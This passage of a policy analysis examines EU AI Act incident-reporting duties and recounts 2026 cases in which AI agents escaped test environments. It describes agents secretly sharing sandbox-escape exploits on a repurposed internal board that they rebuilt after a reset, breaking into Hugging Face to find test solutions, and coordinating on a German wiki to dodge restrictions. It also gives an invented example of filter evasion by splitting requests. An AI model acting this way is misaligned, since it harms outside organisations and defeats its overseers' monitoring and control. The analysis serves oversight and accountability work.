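Another of Martino Lena's examples is that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A careful reader could have suspected this from public documents, since the July card for Opus 5 has sections on the institute's tests and the September card for Mythos 5.1 has none. The Model Report must explain why the company chose its evaluators, but Anthropic could meet that requirement by justifying its choice of METR, without explaining why it left out the institute.

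## What counts as a serious incident and how it must be reported

A Model Report covers harm that a model might do. Once a model has contributed to grave harm, its provider must send the AI Office a serious-incident report. This duty comes from the Act, so it also applies to Meta.

### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

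- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. When a criminal uses a model to cause harm, that use can count as an incident even if the model did not malfunction. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition for infrastructure, so a blackout that engineers fix overnight might not qualify under that heading, though it would count if it led to a death.

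The definition refers to AI systems, while the reporting duty falls on the company that developed the model inside them. The Code deals with this by making the duty depend on whether the involvement of the company's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. OpenAI could therefore have to report harm done through another firm's product.

The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but only for high-risk systems, whose providers report to national authorities under Article 73. The draft expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies with both reporting duties to align their procedures.

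According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers of general-purpose AI*, a provider should report when the "development or use" of its model causes a serious incident. That phrase matters in the dispute over models still in testing.

### The deadlines

Article 55 requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code does, and its full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

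| Report | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Initial | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Initial | Death of a person | 10 days |
| Initial | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
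| Intermediate | Any incident that the company has not yet resolved | At least every four weeks after the initial report |
| Final | Any incident | 60 days after the company has resolved it |

The time limits for the initial report start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. A company must report even without proof if it suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood". The Code makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them. It uses "days" here and "business days" elsewhere, so weekends presumably count.

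A company has resolved an incident once it has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. There is no deadline for this, so an incident could stay open for a year, with the company filing a report every four weeks but no final report.

The five-day period is legally unclear because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the Act's four kinds of harm. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them. A signatory has promised to report serious breaches, so it should probably report this one. But under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations, and a company could argue that it need not report the theft because nobody has yet suffered a listed harm. The AI Office could reply that the theft itself is serious harm to property. Meta never accepted the Code's deadlines, so it would have more room to argue that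 it need not report the theft. It also therefore has no fixed number of days for any report, though officials could use the Code's periods to judge "undue delay".

### The template and an invented example

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that the template's fields follow the information listed in Commitment 9, and that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) says that the Commission wanted to make reports more consistent.

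In a hypothetical case, criminals use a signatory's coding model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records on Friday 1 October 2027. The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere and restores its systems from backups on 9 October. Nobody at the hospital knows that an AI model was involved. On Monday 11 October, a security firm finds the criminals' conversations with the model and alerts the signatory, which matches the conversations to a customer account the same day.

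The table shows the nine items of information and what the company might enter for each.

| Information required | Possible entry | When |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, or the best estimate | 1 to 9 October 2027 | Initial report |
| The harm and its victims | Hospital without records for eight days; patients diverted | Initial report |
| The chain of events | Criminals found a flaw, broke in and locked the records | Initial report |
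| The model involved | Name and version of the coding model | Initial report |
| Material on the model's involvement | Account logs and the recovered conversations | Initial report |
| The company's response, taken or planned | Account closed; new filter in preparation | Initial report |
| Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other hospitals that use the same software | Initial report |
| Root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any failed safeguards | The criminals split the attack into small requests, and the filter checked each one separately | When available, at the latest in the final report |
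| Connected patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses | 40 accounts had tried the same trick without success | When available, at the latest in the final report |

If the company does not yet know something, it says so in the report. It may remove information only where other EU law requires this, for example to protect patients' personal data. The Code's exception for national security laws covers Model Reports but not incident reports. The Code therefore gives an American company no basis for withholding part of an incident report because of a US secrecy law, although that law would still bind the company in the US.

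act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by a group of law firms, remarks that one would expect the template to have a field for the report's status: initial, intermediate or final. The remark suggests that the lawyers did not find one. The omission would be a small nuisance for officials who receive several versions about the same event.

The company first decides which deadline applies. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the company would have two days to report an irreversible disruption. Because the backups worked, the company decides that the disruption was reversible and uses the five-day deadline for a cyberattack.

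| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | Attack on the hospital |
| 11 October | Company learns of its model's involvement |
| 13 October | Deadline if the disruption was irreversible |
| 16 October | Deadline for a cyberattack; company files its initial report |
| 25 October | Hospital tells the company that a patient probably died because of a diverted ambulance |
| 4 November | Ten days after the company learned of the death |
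| 13 November | First intermediate report due |
| 11 December | Second intermediate report due |
| 15 December | Company finishes its new filter and its reassessment of the risk, which resolves the incident |
| 13 February 2028 | Final report due |

The Code does not say whether the death starts a new reporting period if the company has already reported the attack. A cautious company would report the death to the AI Office by 4 November rather than wait for the intermediate report. The AI Office might not receive the root-cause analysis until February, four and a half months after the attack. Meanwhile, other criminals could use the same trick on other companies' models.

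The company must keep its documentation for at least five years. If similar attacks occur within the reporting periods, it may include them in the report on the first attack.

### What the company has to notice and judge

The company in the hospital case learned of the attack by luck. If the security firm had not found the conversations, no reporting period would have started, and the AI Office would not have received a report.

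Signatories have promised to look for incidents. They must consider methods such as monitoring known malware and public forums, and setting up anonymous reporting channels. They must also review police reports, the media, research papers and incident databases, and help customers and other outsiders report incidents. These methods work best for models that run on the company's own computers, where the company has logs. If criminals download an open-weight model and run it themselves, its developer may never see the requests.

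Experience in other industries supports collecting reports from many sources. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air-traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added details to another 7 per cent that others had also reported. In an emergency-room study, medical staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. A regulator that heard only from AI developers would probably miss incidents that hospitals, customers or victims knew about.

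The AI Office has tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and the Code requires signatories to tell outsiders about any direct reporting channels. But a hospital has no reason to use these if it does not suspect that an AI model was involved in an incident.

A company that notices an event must still decide whether it meets the threshold. For example, if a user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the company must judge whether the model indirectly led to the death. The company holds the conversations and makes the first judgement, and it has reasons to prefer the answer that avoids a report. If it decides not to report, officials may never learn about the decision or have a chance to question it.

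Officials see the incidents that companies notice and consider serious, days after the companies find out. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* is therefore too generous in saying that the reporting system gives regulators "real-time visibility" into risks.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not require an incident report, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that "leads to" harm. For example, if police arrested criminals before they used a model's plan to attack a hospital, the company would not owe a report. The law firm guide *How to report serious AI incidents* (OlarteMoure, 2025) describes a serious incident as one that "causes or may cause" harm, which would include near misses.

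Wei and Heim define incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm. These near misses show which safeguards are weak before anybody gets hurt, which is especially important for the gravest risks in the Code, such as a biological attack or the loss of control over a model.

Other parts of the Code do cover near misses. Signatories must consider them when identifying a model's risks, including those involving similar models from other companies. A near miss can also require a company to review its Framework or update its Model Report, and the AI Office receives those updates. In the example, the 40 failed attempts appear in the incident report because they were connected to a successful attack.

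So a near miss can reach the AI Office by another route, but only if the company concludes that the near miss seriously weakens the case for the model's safety. A company that sees each failed attempt as proof that its filter works could report none of them. The Code could close much of this gap by requiring a short periodic summary of near misses.

### Whether companies will report candidly

To make reporting less frightening, the Code includes a statement in its recitals that signatories recognise a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this to EU data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty, but doubts remain about how the principle will work in practice.

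Filing a report is not an admission that the company broke the law, but this protection is limited because the Code does not require officials to ignore the facts in the report. A root-cause analysis that describes a failed safeguard could lead officials to ask whether the company had kept its other commitments, so a company that fears a fine may write less frankly.

Wei and Heim distinguish two aims of incident reporting, which are to help companies and regulators learn how to prevent accidents and to hold someone accountable for those that have happened. They find that systems rarely serve both aims, because the two often require opposite designs. People stop submitting voluntary reports for learning if the regulator that receives them also issues fines. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one modelled on American aviation and another that can lead to audits. The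 American aviation regulator runs at least eight reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

The EU uses one reporting channel for both learning and accountability. It supports learning through root-cause analysis and data on near misses, and accountability through the legal duty to report and the threat of fines. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems also combines these aims. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the guidance's purposes.

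The threat of a fine probably helps with incidents that become public anyway, because a company that stayed silent would be easy to catch. It is less useful for incidents that only the company knows about, because the AI Office then depends on the company's honesty. A separate channel without penalties might bring in more reports of these incidents, especially near misses.

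## What OpenAI and Anthropic told Brussels about the 2026 incidents

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of four cases in which AI agents from OpenAI or Anthropic had used or attacked other people's computer systems without permission. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each step.) In each case, the company had to decide whether it was required to send the AI Office a serious-incident report.

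Any reports the companies filed are confidential, so outsiders depend on Commission spokespeople, unnamed officials and journalists, who do not always distinguish a formal report from an informal briefing. A company that tells an official about an incident has not necessarily filed the report that Article 55 requires.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the platform's systems to find the test's solutions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July.

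Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

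On 23 July, Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital policy, confirmed to reporters that OpenAI had notified the Commission and discussed the matter with it, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He declined to give details. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* counted this as an incident that OpenAI had reported to the AI Office. No other filing about the four cases has such clear public confirmation.

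If OpenAI did identify its agents on 20 July, a notice by 23 July met the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The agents had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways to break out of their test environments. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for roughly two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it. OpenAI reset the board and closed the flaws, but a model still running rebuilt the board within two days. The agents went on sharing exploits and eventually reached Hugging Face.

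On this account, OpenAI knew before the break-in that its agents were cooperating to escape. But until the agents harmed somebody outside the company, this was at most a near miss, and the Act does not require companies to report near misses.

### Whether officials heard before the public

On 31 July, senior Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them on the incidents. One said the companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public", Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

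However, Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, reportedly said that EU authorities had learned of the Hugging Face breach mainly from a company blog, not through formal channels. *EU AI Act Enforcement Powers Activate*, a post by the compliance software seller Captain Compliance, paraphrases the remark but does not quote it or say where he made it.

The officials' claim is better supported, because they would have received the notice themselves. Regnier's statement of 23 July also fits a prompt notice, but it came two days after OpenAI's announcement and so does not prove that Brussels heard first. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, so in its case "before they become public" can only refer to OpenAI's responsibility. The discovery came on 20 July and OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, which left the company about a day to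 inform the Commission in advance. It could plausibly have sent a short message in that time, but not a detailed report.

Benifei may have been right that most of what Europe knew came from OpenAI's public posts, although the Commission would not normally show a member of Parliament a confidential notice. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, similarly complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. It also accused Europe of answering the break-in with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By then the Commission had confirmed the notification but had not disclosed its contents.

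### Anthropic's three breached organisations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environments should have been closed off, but configuration errors had left them connected to the internet. According to Hardwareluxx, the models got in through weak passwords and through access points that required no login.

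Anthropic discovered the three breaches itself in a review of more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face incident. That suggests it learned of them in the nine days between OpenAI's announcement and its own. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had therefore had records of at least one breach for months without noticing it.

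The officials' statement of 31 July is easier to accept in Anthropic's case. Nobody outside the company had publicly described the breaches before it did, so a briefing before 30 July would have given the Commission advance notice. The Indian Express reported that officials expected both companies to send more information and left open the possibility of a formal follow-up.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that Anthropic filed a serious-incident report. The officials said only that they had been informed, whereas Regnier had told reporters on the record that OpenAI sent a notification. According to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents by October, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and followed up with formal requests. Those documents could have included a formal incident report from Anthropic,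 but the description does not show that they did.

### The German wiki

DseWiki, a publicly editable German website for software developers, had been almost inactive for years. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to save results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit flaws in the site.

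Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, discovered this by reconstructing deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to ABC Color, they counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

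The researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Its leadership had known about the wiki for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

OpenAI therefore had time to tell the AI Office before the public found out. If the takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have passed well before 4 September. The least certain point in all four cases is whether OpenAI filed a report in that time.

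### Conflicting accounts of a report on the wiki

On 7 September, the press widely reported that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki incident. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* attributed this to a Commission spokesperson, and The Next Web repeated it. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki incident.

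Regnier's fuller answer, which ABC Color printed in Spanish, helps explain the conflict. He said the Commission was fully aware of the incident and had recently seen several cases of AI systems getting out of control. He then confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He did not say, in the words quoted, which incident the report was about.

The Commission already had OpenAI's July notification about Hugging Face. Regnier may have meant that document, while reporters who had asked about the wiki assumed he was answering their question. Or OpenAI may have mentioned the wiki in an update to its Hugging Face report. That would explain why Reuters said Brussels had received something about the wiki, while Euractiv said OpenAI had not reported it as a separate incident.

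Euractiv's account is more likely to be correct. It appeared 11 days later and distinguished between the incidents, and its reporter had specifically asked the Commission about another unreported case. This remains uncertain, however, because Reuters attributed a clear statement about the German website to the Commission. The safest conclusion is that the AI Office had an incident report from OpenAI by 7 September, which was probably not a separate report about the wiki.

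Regnier also refused to say when the report had arrived. The Next Web considered this the crucial omission, because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". A report sent in July would show that OpenAI acted promptly on Hugging Face, while one sent after 4 September would show only that it reacted to the researchers.

The spokesman did warn that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise and accurate about the measures they intend to take. He did not say that OpenAI's report had failed this test, but his choice of words suggests that he was not satisfied with it. The warning also indicates that officials most want a plan they can check later, so it is not enough for a company to write only that it has "strengthened its safeguards".

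### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software written in the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

OpenAI disputes the most serious allegation, that its agents tried to exploit flaws, and said it could not confirm any such attempts. It said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It has not said publicly when it first learned of the activity. The public account came from the researchers, as it had with the wiki.

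A Commission spokesperson was unusually direct about this case, telling Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. Euractiv published this on 18 September, a week after the researchers' account. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach would have passed even if OpenAI had learned of the activity only from the researchers.

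It is less clear that OpenAI broke the rules. Euractiv and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both describe the missing report as one that the Act requires, but the spokesperson's reported remarks confirm only that it was missing. Euractiv also points out that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If the agents only downloaded public files, they caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition. If they attacked the registry but failed, this was probably a near miss. OpenAI would clearly have had to report the incident only if the agents had done serious harm, or if the Code's wider category of cybersecurity breaches covered what they did.

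### OpenAI's misalignment-reporting framework

On 16 September, 11 days after promising a framework, OpenAI announced it and published a blog post with further examples of misalignment. Euractiv describes the framework as internal and intended to speed up incident reporting.

Part of the problem with the wiki was that weeks passed between the leadership's discovery and the company's public statement. But the framework is OpenAI's own policy and does not change what the Act requires. Agent misbehavior that hurts nobody may belong in a public account of misalignment without counting as a serious incident under the Act. The Next Web had pointed out this category before the framework appeared. Nothing was stolen from the wiki and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline, if any, applied.

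If OpenAI regularly published such cases, the AI Office would benefit as any reader would, but it would not necessarily receive the logs, root-cause analysis or information on near misses that the Code requires in an incident report. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their methods for aligning and controlling models. Those talks could cover the same information, but they are informal and their contents are confidential.

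### Google and Meta

On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the test's scope. Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have said whether Google informed the AI Office, either before or after the announcement.

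There is no public record of Meta reporting an incident of its own to the AI Office either. This is only weak evidence that Meta has had none, because Meta has not promised to look for incidents, as the signatories have.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test

A dispute about Article 2(8) of the Act underlies all these cases. The article excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The drafters clearly wanted the law to cover public trials but not laboratory work. They did not say how it applies when a laboratory test accidentally reaches the outside world.

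If the exemption applies, the Act does not require a company to report such an escape. Otherwise, the company must report the escape if it leads to serious harm, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so.

Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the think tank CEP, argues that the Hugging Face incident probably fell outside the reporting duty. He cites Article 2(8), because the model was unreleased and the test was internal, and Article 55(1)(c), the provision on incidents, because it applies to providers of models already on the market. He concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before release.

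By contrast, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The best support for their conclusion is that one of the models had already been released. OpenAI said in July that the attack came from a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. The Digital SME Alliance points out that Sol was a product available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market, so it should not cover a test of a model already on sale. Küsters mentions only the unreleased model, and his argument is much weaker for Sol.

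OpenAI's later account makes Sol's role less certain. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that a "highly capable, internal-only research model" had primarily driven the incident. The word "primarily" leaves room for Sol to have contributed. Indirect involvement counts, so a supporting role could be enough, though merely being one of several models in the same round of tests might not be.

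OpenAI also wrote that the research model was comparable in scale to Sol. If both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission would count them as one model, which was already on the market. If not, the research model has to be judged separately. OpenAI has not said publicly whether they did.

The AI Office could also cite the phrase "development or use" in the recital on incident reports, since a test is part of development. But a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles, so a company could reply that the phrase refers only to the further development of models already on the market.

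Even if the Act applied, it would require a report only if the harm was serious enough. Hugging Face found that the attack had not affected the other models, datasets or software packages that its customers use, so OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion was not "serious harm to property". The case for reporting is clearer under the Code, which sets an explicit deadline for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's notification to the Commission does not show which reading it accepts, because it may have notified as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

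### The Commission's view

The Commission has defended its authority over escaped models on three different grounds.

In early September, the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it planned to assess each incident individually. This builds on its guidelines on internal use, but a test of hacking skills is not clearly essential to a commercial product or clearly a use that affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission could argue that a company needs such tests before it can responsibly sell a model, but then almost every safety test would count as market placement and Article 2(8) would exempt very little.

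Later that month, the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This argument is stronger for a model that the company intends to sell than for an internal-only research model, which may never reach the market. The statement also did not explicitly extend the incident-reporting duty to models in training.

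The third argument depends on the effects of an escape. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, had written that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Regnier replied in October that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. His reply appears in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Benifei has also said, however, that the Act correctly anticipated the threat of agents going out of control.

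A Commission official gave Euronews much the same view. According to Hardwareluxx, the official said the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and this affects the EU market. This reading has practical appeal because it would let officials act when Europeans are affected and leave ordinary laboratory work alone. But Article 2(8) exempts pre-market testing from the Act unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and it makes no similar exception for tests that affect the market. The Commission could argue that an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one, but a company would answer that real-world testing means a planned trial.

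The effects argument would also apply unevenly to the four cases. The German wiki has the clearest connection to the EU but the least evidence of damage. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, but it is an American company, so the Commission would have to rely on consequences for its European users. Outsiders cannot apply the argument to Anthropic's three organisations because they don't know where those organisations are based.

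Legal experts disagree about how far the Act applies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He sees the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market, so applying it to unreleased models is complicated. He compared the problem to product liability, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asked whether that excuse should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

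Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, wants the Commission to clarify how it interprets the exemption. He told MLex that a case-by-case assessment does not provide legal certainty. He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover models that break out of their tests.

His criticism seems right, because the Commission's three arguments lead to different results for the same incident and a company has only days to decide whether to report. By mid-October, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission had not announced a finding that either company had broken the law. If it does and the company appeals, the EU's courts could decide what Article 2(8) means.

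### How narrowly the companies read the duty

The table sets the seriousness of each case beside what the AI Office is known to have received.

| Case | What happened to the outside system | Who discovered it | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in, confirmed by both companies | Hugging Face | A notification by 23 July |
| Anthropic's three cases | Unauthorised access, confirmed by Anthropic | Anthropic | A briefing before 30 July; a formal report is unconfirmed |
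| German wiki | Takeover of a dormant site; no measurable harm shown | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict; probably no separate report |
| RubyGems | Attempted attack alleged; OpenAI could not confirm it | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" relatively narrowly, since the company reported only the gravest case. This fits the evidence on OpenAI. The company could plausibly say that the Act requires a report only when a listed harm has occurred, and that neither the wiki nor RubyGems involved one. On that view, it did not have to rely on Article 2(8).

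OpenAI's behaviour has other possible explanations. Hugging Face had already made its case public and involved law enforcement before OpenAI identified its agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter from regulators. By contrast, nobody outside the company is known to have been asking about the wiki when OpenAI's leadership found out. OpenAI may have reported only what it expected to come out anyway, whatever it thought the law required. With RubyGems, it may have seen nothing to report. It is unclear from the public record which explanation is right, and OpenAI has not said how it interprets the duty to report.

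Anthropic's conduct is partial evidence against the more cynical explanation. It searched its own records, found breaches that had not become public, and told the Commission before disclosing them publicly. But it did so days after the Hugging Face affair, when silence would have looked especially bad if the breaches were discovered later. The briefing also does not show that Anthropic considered itself obliged to report, since a company can cooperate informally and still hold that the formal duty does not apply to tests.

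Küsters, who has no stake in OpenAI's compliance, thought that even the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules. The companies were therefore not exploiting an obscure loophole. In the United States, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that governments need better requirements for sharing information about such incidents.

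Küsters proposes that the Commission state how companies should report serious incidents during pre-release testing. It could do this in the Code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. A similar body for AI would not have to decide whether an escaped model was legally on the market before investigating.

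Clearer rules would have helped most with the German wiki incident, where OpenAI's leadership had weeks to decide what to tell officials. But they would not have made OpenAI notice its agents' activity on the wiki sooner. The agents had been using the site since 11 May, and outside researchers could reconstruct what they did from the site's public edit history.

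## The AI Office's formal requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to send any provider of a general-purpose AI model a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Commission chooses the questions in these requests, whereas companies decide for themselves whether an event is serious enough to report. The Commission first used this power about three weeks after gaining it, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic directly about their incidents.

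### What the Commission may ask

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets officials ask for the documentation that a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information they need to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The second category is broad enough that officials can ask a company to explain a practice it has never written down, and can ask Meta for much of what other companies put in a Model Report.

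The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a formal request. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons and needs the information for its work.

Each request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information required;
- the deadline;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The article lets the Commission set the deadline. The provider, or its representative in the EU, "shall supply" the information. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains fully responsible for errors and omissions.

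The Commission can request only information it needs to assess compliance. This gives a company one possible ground for objecting, which is that the Act does not cover tests of unreleased models, so questions about them are irrelevant to its compliance. The Commission could reply that it needs the facts to find out whether the Act applies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have raised this objection.

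### The fine for a bad answer

The Act's maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, also applies to failures to answer requests for information properly. According to Mondaq, Article 101 covers companies that, intentionally or negligently, ignore a request or give an inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answer.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. Three per cent of that is about $12.1 billion. This assumes the Commission would count the whole group's turnover, not just that of the subsidiary that provides the models.

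The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of €500 million is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of it. These are upper limits, and the actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. A fine for one careless answer would probably be far lower.

The Commission can fine a company for how it responds to a formal request, even if the company's models fully comply with the Act. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can punish a company just for refusing to answer, misleading officials or obstructing a test of its model. This is the main difference between a formal request and an informal talk, in which a company could stay silent or answer vaguely without risking this fine.

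### Whether companies had to answer the first requests

In some areas of EU law, such as competition, the Commission can request information in two ways. A company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. For models, however, Article 91 mentions only one kind of request, which the provider must answer.

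Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were nevertheless titled "Simple request for information". He founded Prighter, which acts as the EU representative of AI providers, so he has probably seen the letters himself. He also has a commercial interest in companies taking them seriously.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a two-step procedure. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This resembles a simple request followed by a decision.

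The first letters were therefore most likely simple requests, and a company that ignored one would probably have received a second, stricter letter before any fine. The wording of Article 91 suggests that companies had to answer even the first letter. Pisonero Hernández reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said that requests would "become mandatory" in August 2026. The Commission has not published the letters. In October, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the form of those to OpenAI and Anthropic was not publicly known.

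### The year of informal cooperation

Before August 2026, the Commission could not penalise companies for refusing to answer. According to EUbusiness, it planned to work closely with providers during that first year, especially those that had signed the Code. Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach in those months "very cooperative".

By January 2026, the Commission was questioning whether leading companies met their transparency duties, because their disclosures about training data were vague, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was proactively offering access, while talks with Anthropic had been good but had not reached that stage, KFGO reported.

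Shortly before August, the European Commission said that its informal "technical compliance dialogues" would continue and, if anything, intensify. It called them a first tool of choice and said it might use its formal powers where they were not enough. A formal request therefore suggests that officials wanted something they had not obtained through the dialogues, but it does not show whether the company had refused, answered poorly or never been asked.

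### The requests of August 2026

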